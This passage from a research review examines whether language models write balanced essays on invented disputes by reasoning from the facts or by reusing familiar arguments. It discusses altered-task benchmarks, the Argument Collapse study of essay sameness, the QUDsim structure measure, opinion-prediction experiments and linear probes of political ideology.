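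Lewis and Mitchell also tested a different puzzle from the original study, a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing. In the original, the gap was always at the bottom right. When they put it in a random position, GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores did not fall. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, at least on a simple grid, and moving the gap does not seem to require extra counting. But a model can fill a gap at the end by simply continuing the text, which doesn't work for a gap in the middle, so this too may be a problem with the format as well as with the reasoning. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, even though it looks like a more drastic change than moving the gap.

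The two sides disagree partly about what counts as reasoning. Webb and colleagues treat it as one ability among several, which a model can have even if it fails a task because it lacks another skill. The critics ask whether the model can use that ability in unfamiliar conditions. GPT-4's success with the tool supports Webb and colleagues' view, but it doesn't refute the critics' finding that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly without it.

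The same objection applies to a weak essay on Sarnholt. A model that is good at working out why people oppose things may still put the cup makers on the wrong side if it miscounts the cups that need storing between firings.

### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

The models in these early studies are now old. Many newer ones are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Later studies of altered tasks have found performance drops that were small in some cases and large in others.

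*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) reports one of the smaller drops. It tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models on pattern puzzles, first with values from a range of ten and then from a range of a thousand. The larger model, o1, fell from 88% to 86%, and o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 81%. With only 100 puzzles in each set, the drop for o1 could easily be chance. Arithmetic, a side skill in these puzzles, again suffered more than the overall score. Accuracy on the part that depended on it fell from about 80% to 68% for o1 and from 81% to 61% for o3-mini.

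The drops are much larger when the new rules contradict old ones. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models short programs and a full set of rules for running them. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtract and - meant add. Another replaced the symbols with characters from a rare ancient script. Under the normal rules, the models predicted the final result with up to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points as the researchers changed the rules and made the programs more complex. Complexity makes a program harder to follow under any rules, so reliance on the familiar rules can't explain the whole drop.

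These tasks could require a model to keep track of many steps, which is a separate skill. Some of the same researchers reduced this burden in a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), which asked only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke if it stopped. With the meanings of `*` and `/` swapped, for example, `6 * 0` is an error because it now means six divided by zero. The models still relied on what they had learned in training and did especially badly under the changed rules. This suggests that having to write long answers was not the only cause of the earlier failures. But the follow-up covered only open-source models, and some of the programs were hundreds of lines long, so following them was still demanding.

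*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) is closer to the subject of disputes because it is about what characters in a story think and want. It made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Models trained on example answers lost 17% and 14% of their accuracy in two comparisons. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, lost about 8% and 5%, and most of their remaining errors came from edits that had left the right answer unclear. Training method may therefore affect how closely a model follows the facts of a story.

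Recall probably still helps reasoning models. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) looked at competition puzzles in which the solver works out a language's rules from a few examples. The 19 puzzles on which o1 got full marks were mostly about well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese and Turkish. Most were also among the easier puzzles, so familiarity with the language may not be the only reason for the high scores. *Think Fast* (2026) describes a newer set of these puzzles that disguises the languages to make memory less useful.

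The performance gap between familiar and altered versions has narrowed on some tasks but remains, and its size seems to depend on the alteration. Using a wider range of numbers doesn't conflict with the patterns a model has learned, but making a plus sign mean subtract does. Most of the facts about Sarnholt are just unfamiliar, and only the split among the potters goes against a common pattern.

Recall can't explain everything current models do, because they have proved mathematical statements that were open problems. But a model that can find a new proof might still write about a new dispute by reusing arguments from a familiar one, especially if nothing in its training rewarded it for doing better.

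### Essays have no answer key

In base 9, 27 plus 35 is 63, and any other answer is wrong. The letter puzzles are less clear-cut. If a b c d becomes a b c e, the rule might be "replace the last letter with e", which turns i j k l into i j k e. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of the human answers they had marked wrong followed an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 22% of GPT-4's. They took their marking scheme from the original study, in which Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide which answers were correct.

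Essays allow far more good answers than these altered tasks do. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tried to score free-form answers to "what if" questions on both their causal chains and their coverage. All six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows. Such mechanisms do much less to determine how the cup makers would respond to a new firing schedule.

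There is also no agreed way to measure a drop in essay quality. GPT-4's drop in addition can be measured by its accuracy, which fell about 60 points, from 98.2% to 38.6%. A tester could compare the kiln essay with one on a matched real dispute, but would first need a scale that works for both. Even if every reader preferred the essay on the real dispute, they might disagree about whether the model had reasoned better or just had more to say.

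## Do models write the same essay whatever the dispute?

Researchers have no standard to grade these essays against, but they can compare the essays with one another. If a model ignores the facts of a dispute, its essays on different disputes should look alike, and a reader can check this without judging their quality.

Essays can be alike in two ways that are easy to confuse. Different models may write similar essays about the same dispute. For example, five models writing about Sarnholt's kiln might all mention the cup makers' shelves, perhaps only because they all read the same facts and shelves are the obvious problem. A single model may also give the same reasons in different disputes, such as one about the kiln and one about a bus timetable. That model is ignoring the case, even if no other model writes anything similar. Most of the research measures how similar models are to one another,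 and much less of it tests whether a model ignores the case.

### Has anyone run the test?

A search of the research literature in late 2026 found no experiment in which models wrote balanced essays on fully invented disputes. One may still exist on a forum or inside a company. The closest studies use made-up dilemmas for other purposes.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses 450 political dilemmas that GPT-4.1 wrote about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each dilemma comes with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the study examines how a model's stance shifts between them. The model being tested doesn't have to work out the two sides, and the dilemmas follow the usual divisions of American politics.

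The moral dilemmas in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) are closer to Sarnholt. Three models invented 600 of them, following instructions to include several parties with conflicting interests, constraints such as scarcity or loyalty, and generic names and places. But the dilemmas were meant for persuasion experiments, and each ended with a ready-made choice between a supporting and an opposing statement.

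*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, and finds that models respond to them much as they do to rare real concepts. If the same were true of disputes, an invented dispute could stand in for an obscure real one, such as a small-town argument that no newspaper covered. Extending the finding to disputes is a guess, because a concept is much simpler than a dispute.

### Five models and one debate

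The most thorough comparison of essays is *Argument Collapse*, by Yekyung Kim and colleagues at the University of Maryland. Its human essays come from Room for Debate and the magazine *Boston Review*. Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, invited several writers to answer the same question, typically in about 350 words. In *Boston Review* forums, several people reply to a lead essay, typically in about 1,150 words. The team removed debates whose answers change quickly with events, which left 1,039 essays from 195 *Times* debates and 448 from 61 forums.

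They then put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7, and collected 23,381 essays. They asked in three ways:

- A plain request contained only the debate question, and the team repeated it several times for each model.
- A request for variety asked for a whole set of essays at once, which were to differ as widely as possible in their claims, reasons and order.
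- A guided request supplied one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective.

The study shows which arguments a model uses in response to a question, but it doesn't test balanced essays directly, because its essays are opinion pieces and most of them defend one answer.

A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and the supporting reasons from each essay. It then rated how much each pair of arguments from the same debate overlapped. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and its ratings matched each researcher's labels 93% of the time on whether the overlap was substantial.

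Kim and colleagues count an argument as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. The groups differ in size, however, and an argument is more likely to have a match in a large group. They therefore calculate what share would be unique if they drew the same number of arguments from every group:

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ C(|G| − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

Here |G| is the number of arguments in group G, m is the number drawn, d_i is the number of argument i's matches, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that, if argument i is drawn, none of its matches are drawn with it. The formula averages this chance over all the arguments in the group.

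The same essays look more varied in a smaller sample, so a fair comparison needs samples of the same size. Suppose that, of five essays in favour of Sarnholt's new schedule, three argue that it saves firewood, one that it saves jars, and one that it gives the kiln keeper a rest. Among all five, only the jar and kiln keeper essays are unique, a rate of 40%. If we draw only three, those two are still unique whenever they are drawn. A firewood essay is unique only when the other two drawn are the jar and kiln keeper essays, which is one of six possible pairs. The rate is then (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 50%.

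In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments in response to the plain request. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued anything similar. Others wrote about religious purification, how hygiene differs between societies, or the wish for control in suburban life.

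A gap this large is probably real, but two features of the comparison probably widen it. Each model is represented by one typical argument, which leaves out its more unusual essays, while every human essay is included. Editors who invite several people to answer one question also presumably look for people who will disagree, so nine Americans picked at random might repeat one another more.

About 77% of the models' main arguments in the *Times* debates also overlapped substantially with something a human had written in the same debate, which is some evidence that the models were responding to the question. Their arguments closely resembled one another, but in the cleanliness debate the resemblance came from writing about hygiene, which is relevant to that question.

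### Asking for variety

The request for variety partly worked. The share of main arguments that were unique within one model's set of essays ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 62% for humans.

The models still missed much of what people had argued. Each covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments in a debate, and all five together covered 74%. Together they found 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, for example, no model proposed higher entrance fees, which one writer had suggested partly to pay for overdue maintenance.

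Between 40% and 52% of the models' varied arguments in the *Times* debates matched nothing a human had written. That doesn't necessarily make them worse. In a debate about salt shakers on restaurant tables, three models proposed removing the shakers for public health, which none of the six human writers had done. The argument is fairly obvious, and a seventh writer might well have made it.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also found that the instructions matter. Across nearly 7,000 student essays on car-free cities and the electoral college, one way of prompting the AI made the depth of argument vary more, while two others made it vary less. So if a model gives the same answer every time to a plain request, that may be its default rather than the limit of what it can do.

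### Six forums that were mostly too new

The models had probably read some of the older debates. To check whether memory explained why their arguments were so similar, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. The models could not search the web while writing. The pattern remained, with 84.0% of the human main arguments unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

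This check is limited because only Gemini 3.1 Pro has a training cutoff (the date after which nothing was added to a model's training text) earlier than all six forums. One forum postdates GPT-5.5's cutoff and another falls right at it. One postdates Claude Opus 4.7's cutoff. The makers of DeepSeek and Minimax don't disclose theirs.

Recall may also play some part. The models' arguments were unique about twice as often in the six recent forums as in all 61, while the human rate rose only slightly. We would expect this if familiarity with a debate pushes models towards the same arguments. But five models and six forums give only thirty representative arguments, so the difference could easily be chance.

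Memory of the original discussions is unlikely to explain the sameness. The human replies differed a great deal, so a model that had memorised them would have had more variety to draw on.

A new forum can also be about an old subject. A model that has never seen a 2026 forum on immigration has still seen decades of argument about immigration, and can use the stock arguments. The check therefore tests only for recall of one particular discussion. An invented dispute would rule out such recall for every model, and the tester could choose a subject with less history.

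### General reasons and hollow ones

Essays that defend the same position can still give different reasons for it. Kim and colleagues compared the supporting reasons in 16 *Times* debates where at least three people and all five models had defended the same main argument. Of the human reasons, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons on the plain request and 22.9% on the request for variety.

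These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only reasons that the judge labels equivalent count, 95% of the human reasons and 61% of the models' reasons are unique. So the models tended to give closely related reasons more often than identical ones.

The guided request helped less than one might expect. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% of its reasons were unique. This partly answers the objection about invited panels, because the models had some information about each writer's background and their reasons still varied less than the writers' own.

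The reasons also differed in kind. Human writers recommended complex passwords and frequent software patches, or cycle lanes with a physical barrier between bicycles and cars. The models wrote that a security breach harms the public as well as the company responsible, or that crime laboratories should be independent of the police. Kim and colleagues describe the models' reasons as general, hedged and hard to prove wrong. The models' essays were also more cautious overall. On questions with a clear yes and no side, 76% of human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63% of the essays the models wrote in response to the plain request. The description of the reasons is less firm than the counts because it comes from Gemini's summaries of the contrast.

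A general reason can't always be reused in other disputes. The point about crime laboratories would be irrelevant in a debate about cycle lanes. The point about security breaches applies more widely, since it also works for a chemical leak, and is best described as a stock argument. In both cases the model chose a reason that suited the topic, whereas nothing in the hollow essay on Sarnholt, with its "unintended consequences", depended on the topic.

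Reasons that appear on both sides of a debate are more suspicious. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took strong and opposite stances in 26 debates, using the essays models wrote when asked for variety. On average, two opposed essays shared 12.7% of their reasons when models wrote them and 6.5% when people did. Some of this sharing is legitimate. In Sarnholt, the fact that most of the firewood heats cold brick could support either the new schedule or insulating the kiln and keeping the old one. The gap also nearly disappears if only equivalent reasons count as shared, with 0.7% for models and 0.5% for people.

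### Judges that prefer common arguments

Post-training may be one cause of the sameness. Developers often use reward models, programs that score a model's answers, to decide which answers to reinforce. If reward models give familiar arguments higher scores, training could push every company's models towards the same arguments.

Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators on 102 debates in which some essays made an argument that others shared and some made a unique one. Three of the evaluators were reward models and three used a language model as the judge. All six favoured the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates when comparing human essays and in 62% to 72% when comparing essays by models.

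The team also compared 550 pairs of essays in which a human and a model had defended an equivalent main argument. Two reward models trained on human preferences favoured the model's essay in every debate that produced a winner. The three language-model judges did so in 89% to 96% of debates, and a reward model for creative writing was evenly split. Most of the preference remained when the researchers compared only the main arguments and had the human ones reworded, so polished wording doesn't seem to explain all of it.

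So models have an incentive to write this way, but the study doesn't show that the incentive made their essays similar. Common arguments may be common because they are good, in which case a judge would be right to prefer them. Training for even-handedness could also lead models to the same cautious middle position.

### Does the outline change with the topic?

The counts of unique arguments all compare essays on the same debate. To find out whether a model ignores the details of a debate, researchers have to compare its essays on different debates.

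A simple check is whether a model's stance changes from issue to issue. The stance of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did change, though it was usually consistent within an issue. *IssueBench* (2025) examined texts on 212 political issues. On 180 of them, most of the model's texts shared a stance, and on 111 of those the stance was clearly positive or negative. The model was especially positive about social justice and environmental policy.

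The order of an essay seems to change less. Kim and colleagues used Gemini to label each paragraph by its role, then pooled the results across debates. Models were more likely than people to open with their main claim, give some support and finish with a proposal. In the *Times* debates, 29% of the models' supporting paragraphs led straight to a proposal, compared with 12% of the human ones. People more often followed one supporting paragraph with another. Asking for variety hardly changed the models' order. The labels are rough, since Gemini exactly matched the researchers' agreed labels for only 51% of a sample of paragraphs. The researchers themselves agreed exactly on only 54%.

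*QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to compare the structure of texts on different subjects. Linguists call the questions that a text implicitly answers "questions under discussion". Two texts have a similar structure if they answer the same questions, even when the answers have no words in common.

The method, called QUDsim, first divides each text into segments, each on a single topic. GPT-4o removes the names and other details, and writes one or two general questions that each segment answers. It then looks for sentences in the other text that answer the same questions. The similarity of segment i in text S to segment j in text T is:

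sim(S_i → T_j) = (1/|Q|) × Σ |A_q ∩ T_j| / |A_q|

Q is the set of questions from segment S_i, and A_q is the set of sentences in text T that answer question q. The fraction is the share of those sentences that fall in segment T_j, and the formula averages this share over the questions in Q.

For example, one segment of an essay on the kiln might give the questions "Who loses from the change?" and "What would make up for the loss?" Suppose that in an essay on a bus timetable, four sentences answer the question about losers, and three of them are in the second segment. Four others answer the question about making up for the loss, and one of those is in the second segment. The score is (3/4 + 1/4) / 2, or 1/2.

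The method then repeats the calculation from the bus essay to the kiln essay, and combines the two scores, a and b, with the harmonic mean:

QUDsim = 2ab / (a + b)

If the score in the other direction were 1/4, the result would be 1/3. If it were zero, the result would be zero, however well the segments matched in the first direction.

Namuduri and colleagues used this measure on minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one idea. One prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA has to explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In other versions, the secret was that the Earth is the centre of the solar system or that Martians are real. They also compared obituaries of different people, and blog posts.

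The models, especially GPT-4o, often kept the same structure when the prompt changed. Their obituaries of different people were more alike than those written by human journalists. In Gemini's stories about the flat Earth and the central Earth, a leader hears about the secret, learns why the government kept it, and reflects on the upheaval the truth would cause. GPT-4o's flat-Earth story has the same plot. A human writer given the flat-Earth prompt told the story as a series of memories.

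Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether a model ignores the case, but it is small and dated. It used 90 texts by models and only ten by people, and none was a balanced essay. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024 and now far behind the best. Some of the similarity between the NASA stories was also appropriate, because both prompts require somebody to explain a secret to a president.

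The measure is approximate. Its matches scored 0.38 out of a perfect 1 against those of human annotators, barely better than the 0.36 GPT-4o-mini scored when simply asked to rate similarity. Long shared sequences were also rare, with an average of 0.27 runs of three matching segments between texts by two different models.

QUDsim also deliberately strips out content, so it can detect a shared outline but not whether an essay's answers come from the facts of the dispute. Better models and more texts wouldn't solve this problem. Two well-motivated essays, one on the kiln and one on the buses, would get a high score if both explained who loses and what would make up for it. Two essays that answered the same questions without drawing on the facts might get the same score.

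Stories by Zephyr, a small older model, show the same thing. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) gave models false statements and asked for a story in which each one was true. Zephyr used nearly the same plot every time, in which people disbelieve the statement until somebody proves it right, but each story was still about the statement it had been given.

### Six dilemmas, one level of reasoning

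In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the much bolder claim that models' responses to six moral dilemmas were "logically indistinguishable" from one dilemma to the next. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models, on dilemmas that included the trolley problem, whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, and whether to break a promise.

Other language models then scored the responses on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying abstract principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, whereas about half of human reasoning falls in the fourth. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

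But a model can reason at the same level across dilemmas without repeating the same argument. It could appeal to the equal value of lives in the trolley problem, to a patient's autonomy in the doctor's case and to mutual trust in the case of the promise, and all of these could count as stage five. Kasat and colleagues compared the stages of reasoning but not the reasons themselves.

They also rely on an intraclass correlation above 0.90. The version they used ignores any overall difference between the dilemmas, so a high value means that models which scored relatively high on one dilemma also scored relatively high on the others. It could be high even if every model reasoned at a lower stage about stolen food than about trolleys.

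The dilemmas are also famous. Philosophers and psychologists have written about them for decades, usually in terms of principles, so a model could give a high-stage answer to each by recalling that literature. It might answer an unfamiliar dilemma differently. Kasat and colleagues concede other weaknesses: the highest stages resemble what developers reward in post-training, the judges had similar training and might favour the same language, and no people checked the scores.

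The same study also found that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage of Kohlberg's moral scale. Such justifications may be hollow if their principles don't affect the choice. The mismatch is hard to interpret, however, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and two people at the same stage can make opposite choices. Across all the models, the justifications and the choices were fairly strongly related.

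### A template with room for the facts

A study of emotional support shows that a response can follow a template and still respond to the particular case. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies by people and by six older models to posts from people seeking support online. They labelled ten tactics in the replies, such as giving advice or reassuring the person that their feelings are normal. A single flexible sequence of these tactics matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a separate sample. Human replies were more varied, but readers in one of the experiments rated the models' replies as more empathic.

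Paraphrasing, one of the tactics, means restating something the person has written, and it appeared in at least 95% of each model's replies. The replies followed an almost fixed order, but part of their content had to come from the post.

A balanced essay could also begin with the supporters, turn to the critics and end with a compromise every time, and still include details specific to the dispute, such as the cup makers having shelves for only one week's cups.

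## Do models have a general picture of who disagrees and why?

A model that fills a fixed outline with details from a dispute still has to decide which details belong to which side. It could do this for any dispute if training had given it a general picture of who tends to disagree and why. There is good evidence that models have some picture of this kind, but most of that evidence concerns groups they have read about, such as Republicans and Democrats.

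A model may know that trade unions usually oppose privatisation because many texts mention it. In the invented Sarnholt dispute, it has to infer the cup makers' objection from a shortage of shelves. Such disputes test whether a model can derive positions from circumstances, whereas most of the research tests whether it knows which groups already hold which positions.

### Predicting experiments before anyone had published them

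The best evidence that models can predict opinion on new questions comes from survey experiments. Researchers divide people into groups at random, vary what each group reads, and ask everyone the same question. For example, half might read that a new tax would pay for schools, while the other half read nothing. The difference between the two groups' average support for the tax is the effect of the text.

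Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 of these experiments, all of them run on nationally representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative range of Americans would after seeing each text, and then calculated the effect as they would for real people:

predicted effect = average simulated answer in one group − average simulated answer in the other

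The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The published version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In it, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, but it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. The correlation can still be high because doubling every prediction would not change it.

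GPT-4 can't have recalled all of these results, because many of the experiments were not yet public at its training cutoff. The correlation remained high for those experiments. The researchers also tried 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many ways of changing people's attitudes or behaviour. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

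An unpublished experiment can still test a familiar message on a familiar subject, just as a new magazine forum on immigration can repeat old arguments. Even so, this evidence is closer to an invented dispute than an ordinary opinion poll is, because GPT-4 had the text that participants read and could use it to infer their reactions. But it had to predict an average over many people. A model could correctly predict that people like a tax less once they learn its cost, without being able to predict who would object most or why.

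Further training seems to improve this kind of prediction. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments and found that the models became more accurate on studies they had not been trained on, so some of what they learned must have been general. But they may have learned how people fill in surveys, which is only part of knowing why people disagree.

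Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments on people's behaviour in everyday settings, with 78% accuracy. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. The predictions were less reliable for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. People often disagree on these subjects, and the average person's reaction may be a poor guide to any particular person's.

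### Finding left and right inside a network

Researchers can also look for a picture of disagreement inside the model. As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to these numbers to see whether they contain a particular kind of information.

Suppose researchers ask a model to write in the voice of several hundred politicians, whose positions on a scale from left to right are already known from their votes. They record the activations for each politician, h, and look for a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make the following formula as accurate as possible:

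ŷ = w · h + b

Here ŷ is the predicted position, and w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers then test the formula on politicians they left out when fitting it. If it predicts their positions well, the activations contain information about political position that a weighted sum can extract. The weights also define a direction along which changing the activations changes the predicted position.

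Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. If h is (3, 1), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the prediction is 6 − 1 − 1, or 4. If positive numbers mean right-wing, the probe classifies this politician as right-wing.

Steering uses the same direction to change what the model writes. While the model is producing text, the researchers add a multiple of the weights to its activations:

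h′ = h + αw

With α set to −1, the activations in the example become (1, 2), and the probe's prediction drops from 4 to −1, which is on the left. The researchers then check whether the text has become more left-wing too. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model might never use. Steering provides evidence that changing the activations in this direction affects the output.

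Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) report directions of this kind in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) takes such findings to mean that models represent ideology internally, and that it is more than a surface pattern in their text.

That conclusion seems reasonable, but neither method can easily separate political ideas from political vocabulary. One politician might write about "hard-working taxpayers" and another about "working families", and a probe could distinguish them by these phrases alone. Steering could also make an essay sound more conservative by changing its phrases without changing its reasons. Testing a probe on a different kind of text helps. If a probe fitted to politicians also worked on newspapers, it would be less likely to depend on wording typical of political speeches.

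Even a probe that works everywhere in American politics would measure the familiar division between left and right. Sarnholt's potters have no obvious place on that scale, and steering the model along it wouldn't give it information about who needs more shelves. A better probe would detect who stands to lose from a proposal. Researchers could fit it on one set of invented disputes and test it on another with different trades, places and kinds of loss. If steering the model along the resulting direction removed the cup makers' objection and left the rest of the essay unchanged, that would be good reason to think the model represents losses in a general form and uses them to assign positions.

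### The invasion of Ukraine

An event after a model's training cutoff gives a rough test of whether its knowledge of the camps extends to a new issue. In an early example, *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) used GPT-3.5, trained on text up to September 2021, to predict the answers to seven questions in a large American survey from 2022. They gave the model a person's ideology, age, gender and race, and asked for a score and a short letter to the editor from that person's point of view.

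GPT-3.5 predicted people's answers well on several familiar issues. Across ideological groups, its answers on banning abortion correlated with the real ones at 0.98. It did worse on a question about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which came five months after the model's training text ended. Americans of nearly all ideologies supported some involvement by the United States, but GPT-3.5 predicted much less support overall and strong opposition from very liberal people.

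In one letter, GPT-3.5 wrote as a young liberal man who thought the United States shouldn't act as the world's police force and should spend the money on healthcare and education. Sanders and colleagues see this as a natural extension of the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the Iraq War. The letter combines an attitude liberals really hold with a mistaken idea of the new issue, as British Labour voters may have done when they guessed about the Agricultural Trade Bill.

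However, the question gave GPT-3.5 very little information. It mentioned the invasion and the year, but not the reports of atrocities or the fact that a Democratic president was strongly supporting Ukraine. A well-informed American who saw the same question in September 2021 might have made the same prediction. So GPT-3.5 applied an old division to a new issue, but we can't tell whether it would have done so if the question had included a page of facts. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its mistake is weak evidence of what current models would do.

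### How much depends on the party label?

Models that rely on a person's party and little else may look better at predicting opinion than they are. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) examined this in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft. They gave about 30 models the profiles of real Americans from a 2021 survey and asked them to predict each person's answers to 30 questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and trade.

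Getting most of the answers right is easy when most people agree, so they also calculated how many errors a model avoided compared with always guessing the majority's answer:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

PRE stands for proportionate reduction in error. E₁ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority's answer, and E₂ is the number the model made. If the majority guess is wrong about 40 people and the model is wrong about 30, the PRE is (40 − 30)/40, or 0.25. The best model in the comparison, Claude 3 Haiku, predicted 72% of the answers correctly and had a PRE of 0.35, so it made about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority's answer would.

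Shor and colleagues then checked which characteristics the predictions depended on. They fitted the same statistical model to the real and simulated answers and compared how strongly each characteristic was related to opinions. The simulated opinions followed party much more closely than the real ones did, and there was much less evidence that the language models accurately used other characteristics.

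Party is one of the best clues to what an American thinks about guns or abortion, so the problem is relying on it too much, rather than using it at all. GPT-3.5's estimates of support were off by an average of 10 percentage points for all respondents, but by 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The overall error can be that much smaller only if errors about different groups partly cancel out, as they would if a model made both parties more extreme than they are. The overall figure therefore makes GPT-3.5's estimates of each party's views look much more accurate than they were.

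The draft also reports that the models did worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-3.5's average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). However, it correctly predicted which side the majority took on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The data included only 121 Black Republicans, so their real opinions are harder to estimate.

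Another experiment in the draft changed only the order in which the prompt listed a person's characteristics. The researchers tried 100 random orders on 200 people, again with GPT-3.5. The highest and lowest estimates of support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points, and by 10 or more on 13 of the 30 questions. The typical variation was only about one to four points, but a model that worked only from the facts would not vary at all, because their order has no bearing on what a person thinks. A tester who gives a model the facts about Sarnholt in only one order could likewise mistake an effect of that order for a judgement about the potters.

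Some of the stereotyping may come from asking models to play individual people. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of asking GPT-4o mini about the same groups. In one, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group, such as conservative white women. In the other, it directly estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

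When GPT-4o mini played individuals, it often gave the same answer all 20 times. Its direct estimates were closer than these answers to the real spread of opinion in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The model evidently had some information about disagreement within groups that it didn't use when it played their members. A balanced essay describes the parties from outside, so it may draw on more of this information than role-play does. It could mention, for example, that a cup maker with a large barn might not mind the new kiln schedule.

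The survey in this comparison came out before GPT-4o mini's training cutoff, and Gong and colleagues accept that the model may have been trained on summaries of the results. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* includes one way to check for this, a comparison of models trained before and after a survey's publication. Ruling out such leaks would make the percentages more convincing as predictions, but they would still only cover liberals and conservatives on issues those groups have argued about for years.

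### Consistent answers and scattered votes

If a model's picture of political camps consists mainly of their slogans, its positions should be more consistent when a question contains the slogan than when it doesn't. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 46 survey questions on policy, 1,221 bills from the United States Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The models answered as an American voter, a member of Congress or a judge, but the prompts didn't assign them a party.

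For the survey, the researchers scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and calculated how much a model's scores varied. With this scoring, the variance depends only on p, the share of answers that are conservative:

variance = 4p(1 − p)

A model that always takes the same side has a variance of 0, and one that splits its answers evenly has a variance of 1. The models averaged 0.60, which is equivalent to taking the same side in about 82% of answers. Americans who identify strongly with a party averaged 0.61, and the median voter had a variance of 0.79. So on survey questions the models were about as consistent as strong partisans.

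Aldahoul and colleagues scored a model's vote on the bills and court cases by whether it matched the majority of Republicans or of Democrats. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. The researchers describe the models as essentially split between the parties in both settings, and suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative.

The figures support this for court cases but hardly for bills. A variance of 0.99 means a nearly even split, whereas 0.66 means taking one party's side about 79% of the time, only slightly less than in the survey. Bills may offer more clues than cases, since a title about border security or clean energy is a good indication of who supports the bill.

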